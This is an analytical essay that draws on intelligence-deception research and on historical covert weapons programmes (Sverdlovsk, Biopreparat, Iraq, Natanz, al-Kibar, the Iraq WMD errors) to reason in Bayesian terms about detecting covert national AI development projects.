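Deception can fail because the target never receives the false signal, misreads it, or dismisses it. In 1943 the Allies pretended to prepare an invasion of France for that September, but German intelligence judged that Britain lacked the resources, and Germany did not reinforce the coast. A sound independent estimate of what the other side can do, such as how many chips a country could have obtained, gives an analyst similar protection.

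### Whaley's cases

The best-known data on deception come from Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969). Whaley searched official and standard histories for surprise or deception at the start of wars, campaigns and major battles between 1914 and 1968, and found 68 strategic cases in sixteen wars. He added 47 smaller, tactical examples and 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception. His main count excludes one strategic case he added late.

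| | Strategic cases | Tactical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise with deception | 49 | 25 |
| Surprise without deception | 11 | 19 |
| Deception without surprise | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 67 | 47 |

Deception accompanied 49 of the 60 strategic surprises (82 per cent), and surprise followed 49 of the 56 strategic deceptions (88 per cent). Secrecy alone was much less effective. Whaley found that the victims had some more or less specific warning in every case but failed to believe or understand it.

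These percentages do not show how common deception is. Only six cases came to Whaley's attention already labelled as deception. About halfway through the research, he adopted a rule of looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise, which would tend to strengthen the apparent link between the two. Whaley also acknowledges that operations with neither surprise nor deception are "grossly under-represented". Half of the operations in his collection, 84 of 167, involved deception. If there were ten times as many operations with neither, 530 instead of 53, the share would fall to 13 per cent. An analyst who used the collection's share as the base rate would suspect deception far too often.

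The collection is also limited as a guide to covert AI because historians can look for the deception behind a surprise attack once it has happened, but they can't count any covert project that stays hidden. The link between deception and surprise also doesn't prove how much the deception contributed. Daniel and Herbig quote R. F. Hesketh, who worked on the Allied deception before Normandy and warned against claiming undue credit like Aesop's fly, which sat on a chariot's axle and took credit for the dust.

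### Why deceivers confirm what people already believe

Heuer (1981) argues in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that strengthening a target's existing belief is far easier than changing it. Confirmation bias helps the deceiver, especially because new information usually reaches analysts in small pieces, and they can fit each piece into their existing view. In one of Heuer's examples, British intelligence controlled several German agents and tried to discredit one of them so that the others would look more trustworthy. The Germans refused to believe he had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved.

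False information can keep influencing people after they learn it is false. In an experiment that Heuer describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received random feedback about their ability to do so. They continued to believe the feedback after the researchers explained that it was meaningless.

Heuer supports his argument with Whaley's figure of 79 per cent for the share of cases that exploited the victim's preconceptions. That figure is subject to the problems with Whaley's collection, and Heuer says it is difficult to prove that a particular bias caused a particular historical mistake. The laboratory results and the cases are at least consistent with each other.

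The argument applies to both underestimates and overestimates of a rival's covert AI development. An analyst convinced that a rival country lags years behind will readily accept a story that explains away a new data hall, while a planted rumour of a hidden laboratory will easily persuade one who thinks the rival is secretly racing ahead. Sometimes the target also has an interest in the false belief. Daniel and Herbig cite Roberta Wohlstetter's account of how the United States accepted India's assurances that its nuclear research was peaceful, because doing so allowed nuclear sales to continue. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. A government whose companies earn billions from selling chips to a country might be just as willing to believe that country's assurances about its AI research.

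### A hypothesis that nothing can refute

Knowing about deception does not make people good at recognising it. Whaley found ten cases in which an enemy obtained detailed military plans before an attack. The recipients believed all five sets that were fake and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fakes. They were wrong in nine cases out of ten, though ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

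Heuer explains why people also see deception where there is none. Deception is an orderly explanation for confusing events, it fits the idea that enemies are devious, and analysts who detect it look clever. Once people assume deception, they can make almost any evidence fit, so the hypothesis becomes "almost immune to disconfirmation". In November 1977, for example, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack. Sadat made the visit, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

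Fear of deception distorted the CIA's judgment of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in 1964. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had predicted that the Soviet Union would send false defectors to discredit him, and he maintained that any later source who vouched for Nosenko must be false too. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed Golitsyn. On this theory, every confirmation of Nosenko's story was further evidence of the plot. The CIA confined Nosenko for more than three years before it accepted him as genuine.

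An analyst who takes a hall as evidence of a covert project, but would have taken a missing hall as evidence that the project was well hidden, has made an arithmetical error. Under each hypothesis, the probabilities of seeing a hall and of not seeing one must add up to 100 per cent. If seeing a hall is more likely with a project than without one, not seeing a hall must be less likely with a project than without one. By Bayes' rule, not seeing a hall is then evidence against a project.

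If a developer would hide every trace of a project, finding nothing is not evidence for or against the project. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the estimate stays at the base rate. To justify a higher estimate, the analyst needs some other observation, such as the change that Flyorov noticed in the physics journals.

If analysts respond to possible deception by trusting all evidence less, Heuer argues, they rely more on their preconceptions and dismiss as deceptive the reports that contradict what they already think. He recommends listing several hypotheses, some with deception and some without, and working out what evidence to expect under each. He later developed this approach into Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. *Improving Intelligence Analysis* adds that analysts should not drop a reasonable hypothesis at this stage merely because there is no evidence for it. They can therefore keep a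 deception hypothesis on the list, at a probability that reflects how common such deceptions are.

### When the developer knows the indicator list

A developer who knows which signs observers look for can try to avoid showing them. Suppose the list of signs becomes public and some developers find ways to avoid showing a large hall, while 10 per cent of innocent countries still have one, as in the earlier example. With the same base rate of 5 per cent, the estimates change as follows.

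| Countries with a project that show a hall | Likelihood ratio of a hall | Estimate if there is a hall | Estimate if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 17% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 2 | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.6% | 5.3% |

As developers adapt, the presence or absence of a hall becomes weaker evidence of whether a country is hiding a program. In the last row, a hall is slight evidence of innocence, because only countries with something to hide take care to avoid one. An analyst who keeps using the old ratio of 4 will wrongly suspect countries with battery factories and wrongly clear countries that have concealed their halls.

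An indicator can also lose value through repeated false alarms. Heuer notes that a deceiver might provoke several alerts so that observers take the next one less seriously. In Whaley's data, false alerts preceded 17 of 102 surprises but only 3 of 61 operations without surprise. In at least five of the 17, some of the warnings were correct when given, but the attacker then postponed. Inspectors could likewise dismiss a correct warning if they find no computers at a half-built site and permanently rule it out.

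Keeping the list of monitored indicators secret would help an intelligence service, but parties to an agreement have to negotiate what they will monitor. The service can still learn from attempts at evasion. Whaley found that intelligence analysts exposed camouflage only to correct their maps of the real forces, and did not study the pattern of the fakes to see what the enemy wanted them to believe. A fake can reveal far more than the thing it imitates. Suppose observers would catch faked factory records in 10 per cent of countries with a covert project and 0.2 per cent of countries without one. The likelihood ratio is 50, so catching a country faking records would raise the estimated probability that it has a covert project from 5 to about 72 per cent.

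### Costly indicators and independent channels

Some traces are easy to suppress. A developer can tell researchers to stop publishing, so the lack of papers soon becomes uninformative. Electricity use is harder to suppress because a developer who wants to train a large model has to power the chips, and can reduce the demand only by running fewer of them or waiting for more efficient ones. Builders may be able to partly conceal a data centre, but this takes money and time. This kind of indicator remains more useful after it becomes public, and developers who do suppress it may end up with a smaller or slower project.

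Faking evidence also takes resources, and some kinds take more than others. Anyone can write a memo about an imaginary laboratory, but a convincing imitation of a 100-megawatt data centre might have to use a great deal of real power. Even evidence that is hard to fake can be ambiguous, since ordinary data centres also give off heat.

Whaley noticed that some channels are too useful for their owners to falsify often. The BBC would have damaged its reputation by broadcasting much false news, and the Soviet press had to pass accurate policy guidance to lower officials. Such channels are only relatively reliable, since Joseph Goebbels let the German press and radio be used in at least two major deceptions in 1941 and 1942. Orders to equipment suppliers may be a comparable channel for AI, because a developer who sends false specifications gets the wrong equipment.

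Observers are also better protected if no single deceiver controls all their channels. Bacon's *Second World War Deception* examines six Allied operations and lists control of every key information channel among seven reasons for their success. In Britain, the Allies had turned the whole German spy network, and German reconnaissance flights were declining. Daniel and colleagues describe deception as more difficult and less predictable around the Mediterranean, where independent German agents kept reporting. For several years, Germany likewise ran all the Allied agents in the Netherlands who reported by radio.

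Suppose a developer has a one in two chance of corrupting any one of three sources of evidence. If the sources are independent, the chance of corrupting all three is one in eight. If they are building permits, grid data and the company register, and one ministry controls them all, the chance may still be one in two. Foreign suppliers' records or an observer's own satellite images would therefore add more than another document from the same government. But independent sources do not help someone who refuses to believe them. Dozens of clues about the German attack reached the Soviet Union in 1941, and Stalin seems to have dismissed them as Allied provocations.

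### Can a deception last for years?

The strongest reason to doubt that a large AI project could deceive observers for long is that it would have to keep changing its false story to fit the facts as they changed. One expert whom Daniel and Herbig cite estimated that a deception should be 80 to 90 per cent true, and Daniel and Herbig think that events eventually expose almost all deceptions. A military deception often needs to work for only a short time. For example, the false threat of a second landing at Calais held German forces there for about six weeks after D-Day.

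A covert AI project might need to maintain its cover story for years, and the risk of exposure grows over time. If the chance of a revealing contradiction were 3 per cent a month, a figure invented for illustration, a two-month deception would be exposed about 6 per cent of the time and a three-year one 67 per cent of the time.

This argument is weaker against denial, which requires fewer false statements. Heuer notes that people often overlook missing evidence, so a deceiver risks less by leaving something out than by asserting something false. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. The claim that deceptions eventually come to light is also based only on deceptions that were discovered.

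### False evidence made with AI

Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, predicts that AI will flood observers with false material in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He describes a country that makes ten deepfake phone calls for every real call of intelligence value, so a call intercepted at random would have a one in eleven chance of being real. He argues that human sources would become more valuable because they could say which calls were genuine. But if a source judged both real and fake calls correctly 90 per cent of the time, a call that the source identified as real would have only a 47 per cent chance of being real.

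AI could also make long deceptions easier. Mulligan points out that few people have the skill to invent a false identity and keep supplying believable reports, but a language model can generate a backstory and unlimited further detail. Human sources could also use language models to fabricate reports, which weakens his case for relying on such sources. He still expects AI to undermine human sources less than technical collection.

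The evidence for a flood of fabricated intelligence is still limited. Mulligan cites deepfake frauds that have fooled sophisticated businesses, but he says only that agents "may already be" using AI to fabricate intelligence. He says his article is about what intelligence services ought to do, and calls its argument that human sources will remain important more speculative than the rest. He acknowledges that methods for detecting deepfakes are improving, as are ways to defeat them. He also suggests using AI to check agents, and mentions a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field.

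A flood of fakes would do the most damage to evidence that is easy to fabricate. Suppose a genuine leaked document about a hidden laboratory would appear in 20 per cent of countries with a covert project, and a false one in 1 per cent of countries without. The likelihood ratio is 20, enough to raise the estimated probability that a country has a project from 5 per cent to 51 per cent. If convincing AI-made leaks then began to appear in 20 per cent of all countries, whether or not they had a project, the ratio would fall to about 1.7 and the same document would raise the estimate only to about 8 per cent. A whistleblower with real documents would be much harder to believe. Fabricated documents don't change a site's power use or heat, however, so measurements of these would keep their value if observers made them themselves or got them from someone they had good reason to trust.

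## Secret weapons programmes that were found late or missed

Several governments have hidden large weapons programmes from inspectors and rival intelligence services for years. The programmes of the Soviet Union, Iraq, Iran and Syria are among the best documented, so it is possible to compare what evidence observers had, how they explained it, and what finally changed their minds. All four governments had signed treaties that restricted the work they were hiding.

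### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city that foreigners could rarely enter. The city had a military laboratory called Compound 19. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. The first press report appeared that October in a small Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace the American response through declassified documents. A CIA report of 15 October treated a weapons accident as only one possible explanation. Fuller reports in early 1980 first gave analysts a reason to look for an epidemic in satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city.

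The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which was a good cover story because anthrax was common in the area. A Soviet count recorded 156 outbreaks among animals in the surrounding region between 1949 and 1978. Vets had also reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and he doubted the accident theory, which rested mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Investigations, some involving Meselson, also failed to support another American accusation, that Soviet allies were using a poison called yellow rain in South-East Asia. After Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States in 1988, Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with current knowledge.

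Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the anthrax outbreak. Meselson then took a team to Sverdlovsk, where autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the spores. The team reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site, and that livestock had died further along the same line. The spores had escaped because maintenance staff failed to replace a filter.

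American analysts had been right about the accident but wrong to explain nearly two months of deaths by supposing that some victims had eaten infected beef. They had assumed that inhaled anthrax kills quickly, but rediscovered studies from the 1950s showed that it can take weeks to cause symptoms. Meselson had been right to object that there was no evidence of intestinal anthrax. The two sides still disagreed about the amount released. Meselson estimated a gram or less, which could have come from defensive research that the convention allowed, while American specialists thought that the release must have involved pounds.

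Sverdlovsk drew attention to one site, but the programme was much larger. Since the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had been building Biopreparat, a huge research organisation with a civilian cover. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in late October 1989 and revealed Biopreparat's scale and its work on genetically engineered pathogens. Some scientists had doubted the American accusations, which turned out to have understated the problem.

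Soviet officials continued to conceal the programme after the defection. The American and British ambassadors protested on 14 May 1990, and the next day a Politburo member sent President Gorbachev a highly selective account of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met his American counterpart with talking points that read, "We have no biological weapons." Hoffman's documents show that Soviet officials lied to one another as well as to foreigners, so even a sincere denial from a senior politician may be weak evidence. Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

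### Iraq's unexpected route to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which a plant produces by separating a rare form of uranium from the common one. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enrichment. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, writes that Iraq acquired the technology largely without other countries knowing, and that it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War stopped the programme.

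In June 1983 the CIA reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". It judged that Iraq could have a weapon by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier provided a large reactor fairly soon. The absence of a reactor deal was real evidence against a plutonium programme but almost none against an enrichment programme, because enriching uranium does not require a reactor. The analysts had themselves assumed that Iraq would need a reactor, so Iraq did not have to mislead them on this point.

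The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, inspected Iraq throughout its secret nuclear weapons programme and verified the material that Iraq declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the inspection system of the time was not designed to find secret facilities, and that it also missed those in Iran, Libya and Syria.

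Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The UN Security Council then gave them far wider powers. In June 1991, helped by a defector's account, they photographed trucks carrying away the large electromagnets that Iraq had used to enrich uranium. The United States had used the same method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few people expected another country to use it.

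### Natanz, Fordow and al-Kibar

Iran built an underground plant at Natanz for centrifuges, spinning machines that enrich uranium. An exiled opposition group announced the site in August 2002 and usually gets the credit for exposing it, but Baker finds it a compelling argument that American intelligence had tipped off the IAEA first. Iran said the plant would make fuel for power stations and did not have to be declared yet because it had received no nuclear material. After that, the dispute was mostly about the plant's purpose.

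In September 2009, Iran wrote to the IAEA to disclose a smaller plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Western governments announced the plant shortly afterwards. According to a report that Baker cites, Iran sent the letter only after learning that Western intelligence had found the plant. A researcher who counted Fordow as a voluntary declaration would therefore miss a successful detection.

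Syria hid a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, inside a building that did not look like a reactor. American officials later said that their analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not work out its purpose. In spring 2007 they received photographs taken inside the building, which showed a reactor like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israeli jets destroyed the reactor that September.

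Western agencies told the IAEA about al-Kibar only after the bombing. Syria ignored some of the agency's questions and gave false answers to others. It said, for example, that one suspicious material was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents said it was for acid filtration. The false answer was more useful to the inspectors than a refusal, because they could check it. Even so, the IAEA never carried out a special inspection, and it did not conclude until 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

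### How long detection took

The dates below are approximate. The third column gives the earliest publicly reported date when outsiders had firm evidence, though intelligence services may have known sooner.

| Hidden work | Start | Firm evidence outside the country | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Biopreparat | Mid-1970s | October 1989, from a defector | About 15 years |
| Iraqi enrichment | About 1982 | Mid-1991, from inspectors and a defector | About 9 years |
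| Natanz plant | About 2001 | By August 2002, from intelligence and an exile group | 1 to 2 years |
| Fordow plant | 2006 or 2007 | By September 2009, from Western intelligence | 2 to 3 years at most |
| Al-Kibar reactor | About 2001 | Spring 2007, from photographs taken inside | About 6 years |

These intervals depend heavily on what counts as the start and what counts as detection. Iran began its centrifuge work in 1985, so the interval for the whole programme, rather than for the Natanz plant, is about 17 years. According to Miller, North Korea began building its Yongbyon reactor in 1980, and the United States noticed the construction in 1982. American analysts realised in 1984 that the reactor was larger than they had thought and better suited to making plutonium, and officials became convinced in 1989 that North Korea wanted a bomb. The interval is two, four or nine years, depending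 on which of these events counts as detection. Anyone who uses nuclear detection rates in a model of covert AI projects has to choose among such figures.

The larger data sets measure the accuracy of intelligence estimates rather than the time to detection. Miller uses 60 declassified American assessments, collected and coded by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, of 15 countries that pursued nuclear weapons. When the country had no nuclear power reactor running or under construction, 51.5 per cent of assessments underestimated its weapons programme and 15.2 per cent overestimated it. When it had one, 14.8 per cent were underestimates and 48.1 per cent were overestimates. A visible civilian industry drew attention and changed the kind of mistake that analysts made, but it barely improved their accuracy, with about a third of assessments correct in the first group and 37 per cent in the second.

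Miller warns that governments declassify documents selectively and may have held back their worst underestimates. But if the pattern carries over to AI, observers will tend to exaggerate hidden work in countries with many openly operating data centres and overlook it in countries with few.

*Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* covers 199 testable judgements about countries' nuclear intentions in American estimates from 1957 to 1966. In 1957 and 1958, 18 of the 32 predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons were wrong, as were 4 of the 11 that a country would not. From 1960 onwards, both kinds of prediction were right more than 84 per cent of the time. However, in January 1961 an official review examined why American intelligence agencies had been slow to detect Israel's programme, and recommended collecting more intelligence and sharing it more widely.

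Small enrichment plants have been much harder to find. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the history of the gas centrifuge. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, it covered 21 programmes, and 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Miller, citing the same work, writes that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. This suggests that a centrifuge workshop can operate for a long time without outsiders noticing, although many of these countries were not trying to build a bomb and so should not be counted as missed weapons programmes.

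### Which sources exposed the programmes

The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries, and its ordinary procedures discovered none of them. Baker finds that its investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran started mainly or entirely because national intelligence agencies told it where to look. In Iraq it was using its special post-war powers. The intelligence agencies' most important sources seem to have been people inside the secret programmes, or their documents. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik revealed details of the Soviet biological weapons programme that a decade of argument about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak had not. Photographs from inside the al-Kibar building in Syria showed that it housed a nuclear reactor, which satellite images had left uncertain.

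Insiders are valuable but rare sources. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who also defected, said that it employed about 30,000 people at its peak. If the average was only 10,000, and one employee in a thousand talked each year (the illustrative rate used earlier), about ten would have talked every year. Instead, the West waited some fifteen years for a source of Pasechnik's rank. Junior staff may have talked without knowing much, and the Soviet Union made both travel and treason extremely dangerous.

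Imagery was most useful once somebody knew where to look, as at Compound 19. Libya's purchases partly exposed its programme. In October 2003, two months before Libya renounced the programme, Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts there. But inspectors failed to notice South Korea's purchases for a weapons programme in the 1970s. Accidents and unrelated events helped expose programmes more than any plan for collecting intelligence would have assumed. A missing filter started the Sverdlovsk affair, and a war over Kuwait opened Iraq to inspectors.

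Inspectors were better at testing existing suspicions than at raising new ones. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* concludes that inspectors can verify declarations at declared sites with high confidence, but that undeclared stocks and production may still exist. The best counterexample is North Korea, where the first inspections revealed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Inspectors could discover this because they had a North Korean declaration to compare with physical samples.

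After Iraq, governments agreed on the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA much easier access to suspicious sites. Baker knows of no major failure in countries that have accepted it, but also knows of almost no country that has tested it by running a weapons programme. In 2021 the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both the Protocol and ordinary inspections had undeclared activities.

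### The programmes nobody found

In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Vipin Narang, a political scientist who classifies how states pursue nuclear weapons, calls hiding a programme "a very risky strategy, as most get caught along the way". His examples are Libya, Iraq and Syria. Like Whaley's collection of deceptions, the list leaves out cases that were never discovered, so the share of hidden programmes that get caught is unknown.

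The same problem makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose 100 secret programmes start in the same year and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposure every year. On average, exposure takes ten years. A historian who studies them after ten years will know of about 65 programmes, which took an average of only 4.6 years to be exposed. The other 35 are still hidden and will raise the average when they are exposed.

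Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes have stayed completely hidden. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, and both require other countries to know about the weapons. New leaders also sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. South Africa supports the second reason. It built six bombs, dismantled them, and disclosed them in 1993. American intelligence had mostly underestimated the programme. The deterrence argument is weaker for AI, because a government could gain more by using a powerful system secretly for research or hacking than by revealing it.

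The choice of cases is also biased in the opposite direction. Historians write about Iraq and Biopreparat because the failures to detect them were striking, and write less about programmes that foreign governments noticed early. For example, the United States put pressure on Taiwan and South Korea in the 1970s, and both gave up their weapons programmes before the end of the decade. Because the biases run in both directions, five famous cases of concealment cannot show how long detection typically takes.

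### From uranium to computing

Nuclear material leaves physical traces that software does not. When the IAEA took samples at three suspected sites in Iran, it found processed uranium particles at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. Inspectors also found such particles at al-Kibar after Syria had cleared the ruins. An AI model is a file, so its developer can copy it elsewhere and use the chips for ordinary work. An inspector who arrives a year later may find a data centre and no sign of what was trained there. The international network of nuclear test sensors has also detected all six of North Korea's tests, but an AI project doesn't need anything like a nuclear test.

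Even nuclear programmes can be hard to detect from the traces they leave. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* reports that no robust system for detecting secret programmes from their emissions is in use, partly because of cost and simple countermeasures. Uranium particles have mostly helped inspectors who were already at the right site.

Frontier AI projects are easier to find than modern enrichment plants because they use much more electricity. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces Kemp's comparison of two generations of enrichment technology. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee covered 44 acres under one roof, employed some 12,000 people at its peak, and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant able to make enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run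 on a single diesel generator. A one-megawatt generator could power only about 770 H100s, and a frontier AI project's electricity use today is much closer to Oak Ridge's.

The plant needed to enrich uranium shrank from 44 acres to the size of a cafeteria in about twenty years, and more efficient chips and training methods could likewise shrink the facility needed for a given level of AI capability. Kemp argues that nuclear weapons technology has stood still while ordinary countries' industrial skills have caught up with it. Advanced chips, by contrast, keep improving, and few firms can make them. A country that relied on domestic manufacturing would therefore find it hard to reach the frontier of AI, though it might eventually match a system that had once been dangerous.

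Spies and defectors may be more useful against AI projects than the physical differences suggest. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* examines Soviet spying in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and what spies could pass on about AI. The Soviet Union received about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured the Soviets that it was not disinformation. The essay argues that stolen ideas will matter less if progress in AI comes mainly from more computing power, and that researchers' unwritten judgement about which problems to pursue is hard to steal. Both points concern copying a project. A source who only wants to expose one needs to convey much less, perhaps a location and the number of chips. The essay also suggests that motives such as nationalism, money and a belief in open publication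 might lead AI researchers to pass on secrets.

The Manhattan Project shows that a programme can be secret from some groups but not others. At its peak it employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Most of the American public learned of it only after Hiroshima, by which time Soviet intelligence had been reading its documents for years. A covert AI project could similarly be known to one rival's spies but hidden from everyone else, including the body responsible for enforcing a treaty.

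Baker is cautiously optimistic that inspectors could verify limits on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips, if governments first develop ways to inspect the chips without exposing commercial secrets and build at least a basic inspection system. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that need no cooperation from the suspected country, such as satellite images, whistleblowers and energy monitoring, and gives a precedent for each. Several of the precedents are far removed from detecting secret AI development. The one for whistleblowers is a fraud case against the bank Merrill Lynch, and the one for energy monitoring is economists' use of electricity data to question China's growth figures. These cases show that the methods can expose false statements, but not how often they would find a hidden data centre.

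Wasil and colleagues want detection to come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. By that standard, even slow detection of nuclear weapons programmes was sometimes good enough. Iraq still had no bomb after about nine years, and Syria's reactor had not started operating after six. AI may allow much less time. If projects had the same chance of being exposed each year, and exposure took six years on average, observers would find only about 31 per cent of them within two years. A covert AI project that needed two years to produce a dangerous system would therefore usually finish before it was found, unless its power use and chip purchases exposed it much sooner than nuclear programmes were exposed.

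## False alarms and what they cost

Western intelligence agencies missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme before 1991, and their fear of missing another helped cause a well-documented false alarm. In October 2002, the American agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement for policymakers, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons, and probably had chemical weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no biological weapons, no substantial chemical stockpiles, and no attempt to restart nuclear weapons work after 1991.

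The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by the presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, reconstructs how US intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies based their judgement about nuclear weapons mainly on Iraq's purchase of metal tubes, and their judgement about biological weapons mainly on a single informant.

### The aluminium tubes

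As late as December 2000, US intelligence agencies thought Iraq had taken no major steps towards a new nuclear programme. In March 2001 they learned that it was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuge rotors. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. Both agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and the CIA pointed to this agreement when it briefed senior officials.

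The agreement was weak evidence that Iraq was building centrifuges, because Iraq also had an ordinary use for such tubes. In 1996 it had told inspectors about rockets that used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions. It needed these tubes whether or not it was building centrifuges, so the purchase should have barely changed an analyst's estimate of the chance that it was.

Other details fitted rockets better than the CIA thought. Fourteen countries, including Russia and Switzerland, had used the same alloy in their rockets. The agencies took the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes without the tight tolerances. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this inefficient size to make one bomb a year, but it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000. The army's specialists in conventional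 weapons called the rocket explanation highly unlikely, but they did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket.

A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, which would have been an easy way to test whether the tubes were for centrifuges. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already concluded that they were.

Iraqi engineers had in fact demanded very precise tubes partly because their rockets were inaccurate and their superiors wanted quick results, so they tightened the specifications without working out what was wrong. The rocket programme also accepted cruder tubes made in Iraq, which the Survey Group had some trouble explaining. Innocent organisations also act illogically, and an analyst who expects them to be perfectly logical will suspect too many of them.

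### Curveball

The informant, code-named Curveball, was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had gone to Germany. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 of his reports about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American intelligence agencies had earlier estimated that Iraq could have such weapons, but in 2002 they stated with "high confidence" that it did.

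No agency had properly checked him. German intelligence refused to let Americans question him, and the Pentagon service saw its job as passing on his reports and left validation to the analysts. The analysts could judge only whether his story was technically plausible, and that is what they meant by calling him "credible" in the estimate. Policymakers would naturally have taken the word to mean he was trustworthy.

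There were warnings that Curveball was unreliable. Satellite images showed a wall across a path that his mobile laboratories supposedly used, but analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to fool them. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it still thought much of his reporting was true. A CIA division chief said that a German representative told him over lunch that autumn that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief at first gave this little weight because he assumed there were other sources. CIA operations officers challenged Curveball's reliability at a heated meeting in December, but the analysts prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the material at the United Nations in February 2003 without hearing of these doubts.

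Besides its main source, the estimate cited three others for the laboratories, but each had supplied only one report. One of them later withdrew his story. The CIA and a foreign service had already judged another to be a fabricator, and the Pentagon had issued a warning about him in May 2002. But nobody retracted his report, so analysts started using it again in July. The WMD Commission found a similar problem in the President's daily intelligence briefing, where frequent articles on one topic made it seem that confirmation was mounting, even when they all came from the same source.

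### When searches find nothing

Because Iraq had concealed its earlier programme so well, analysts started to count contrary evidence in favour of their theory. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. UNSCOM, the United Nations inspection body that worked in Iraq until 1998, had searched for mobile laboratories and had failed to find any. The CIA wrote in a memorandum that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

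Suppose an analyst was 80 per cent sure that the laboratories existed, and thought the inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of finding them if they did. An unsuccessful search should have lowered the estimate slightly, to 74 per cent, but the memorandum treated it as evidence that the laboratories existed.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. It also examined documents about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq and immediately recognised them as forgeries. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The State Department's intelligence bureau had suspected forgery since October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The CIA agreed only in March 2003, the week before the invasion began and four days after the IAEA's director told the Security Council about the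 forgeries.

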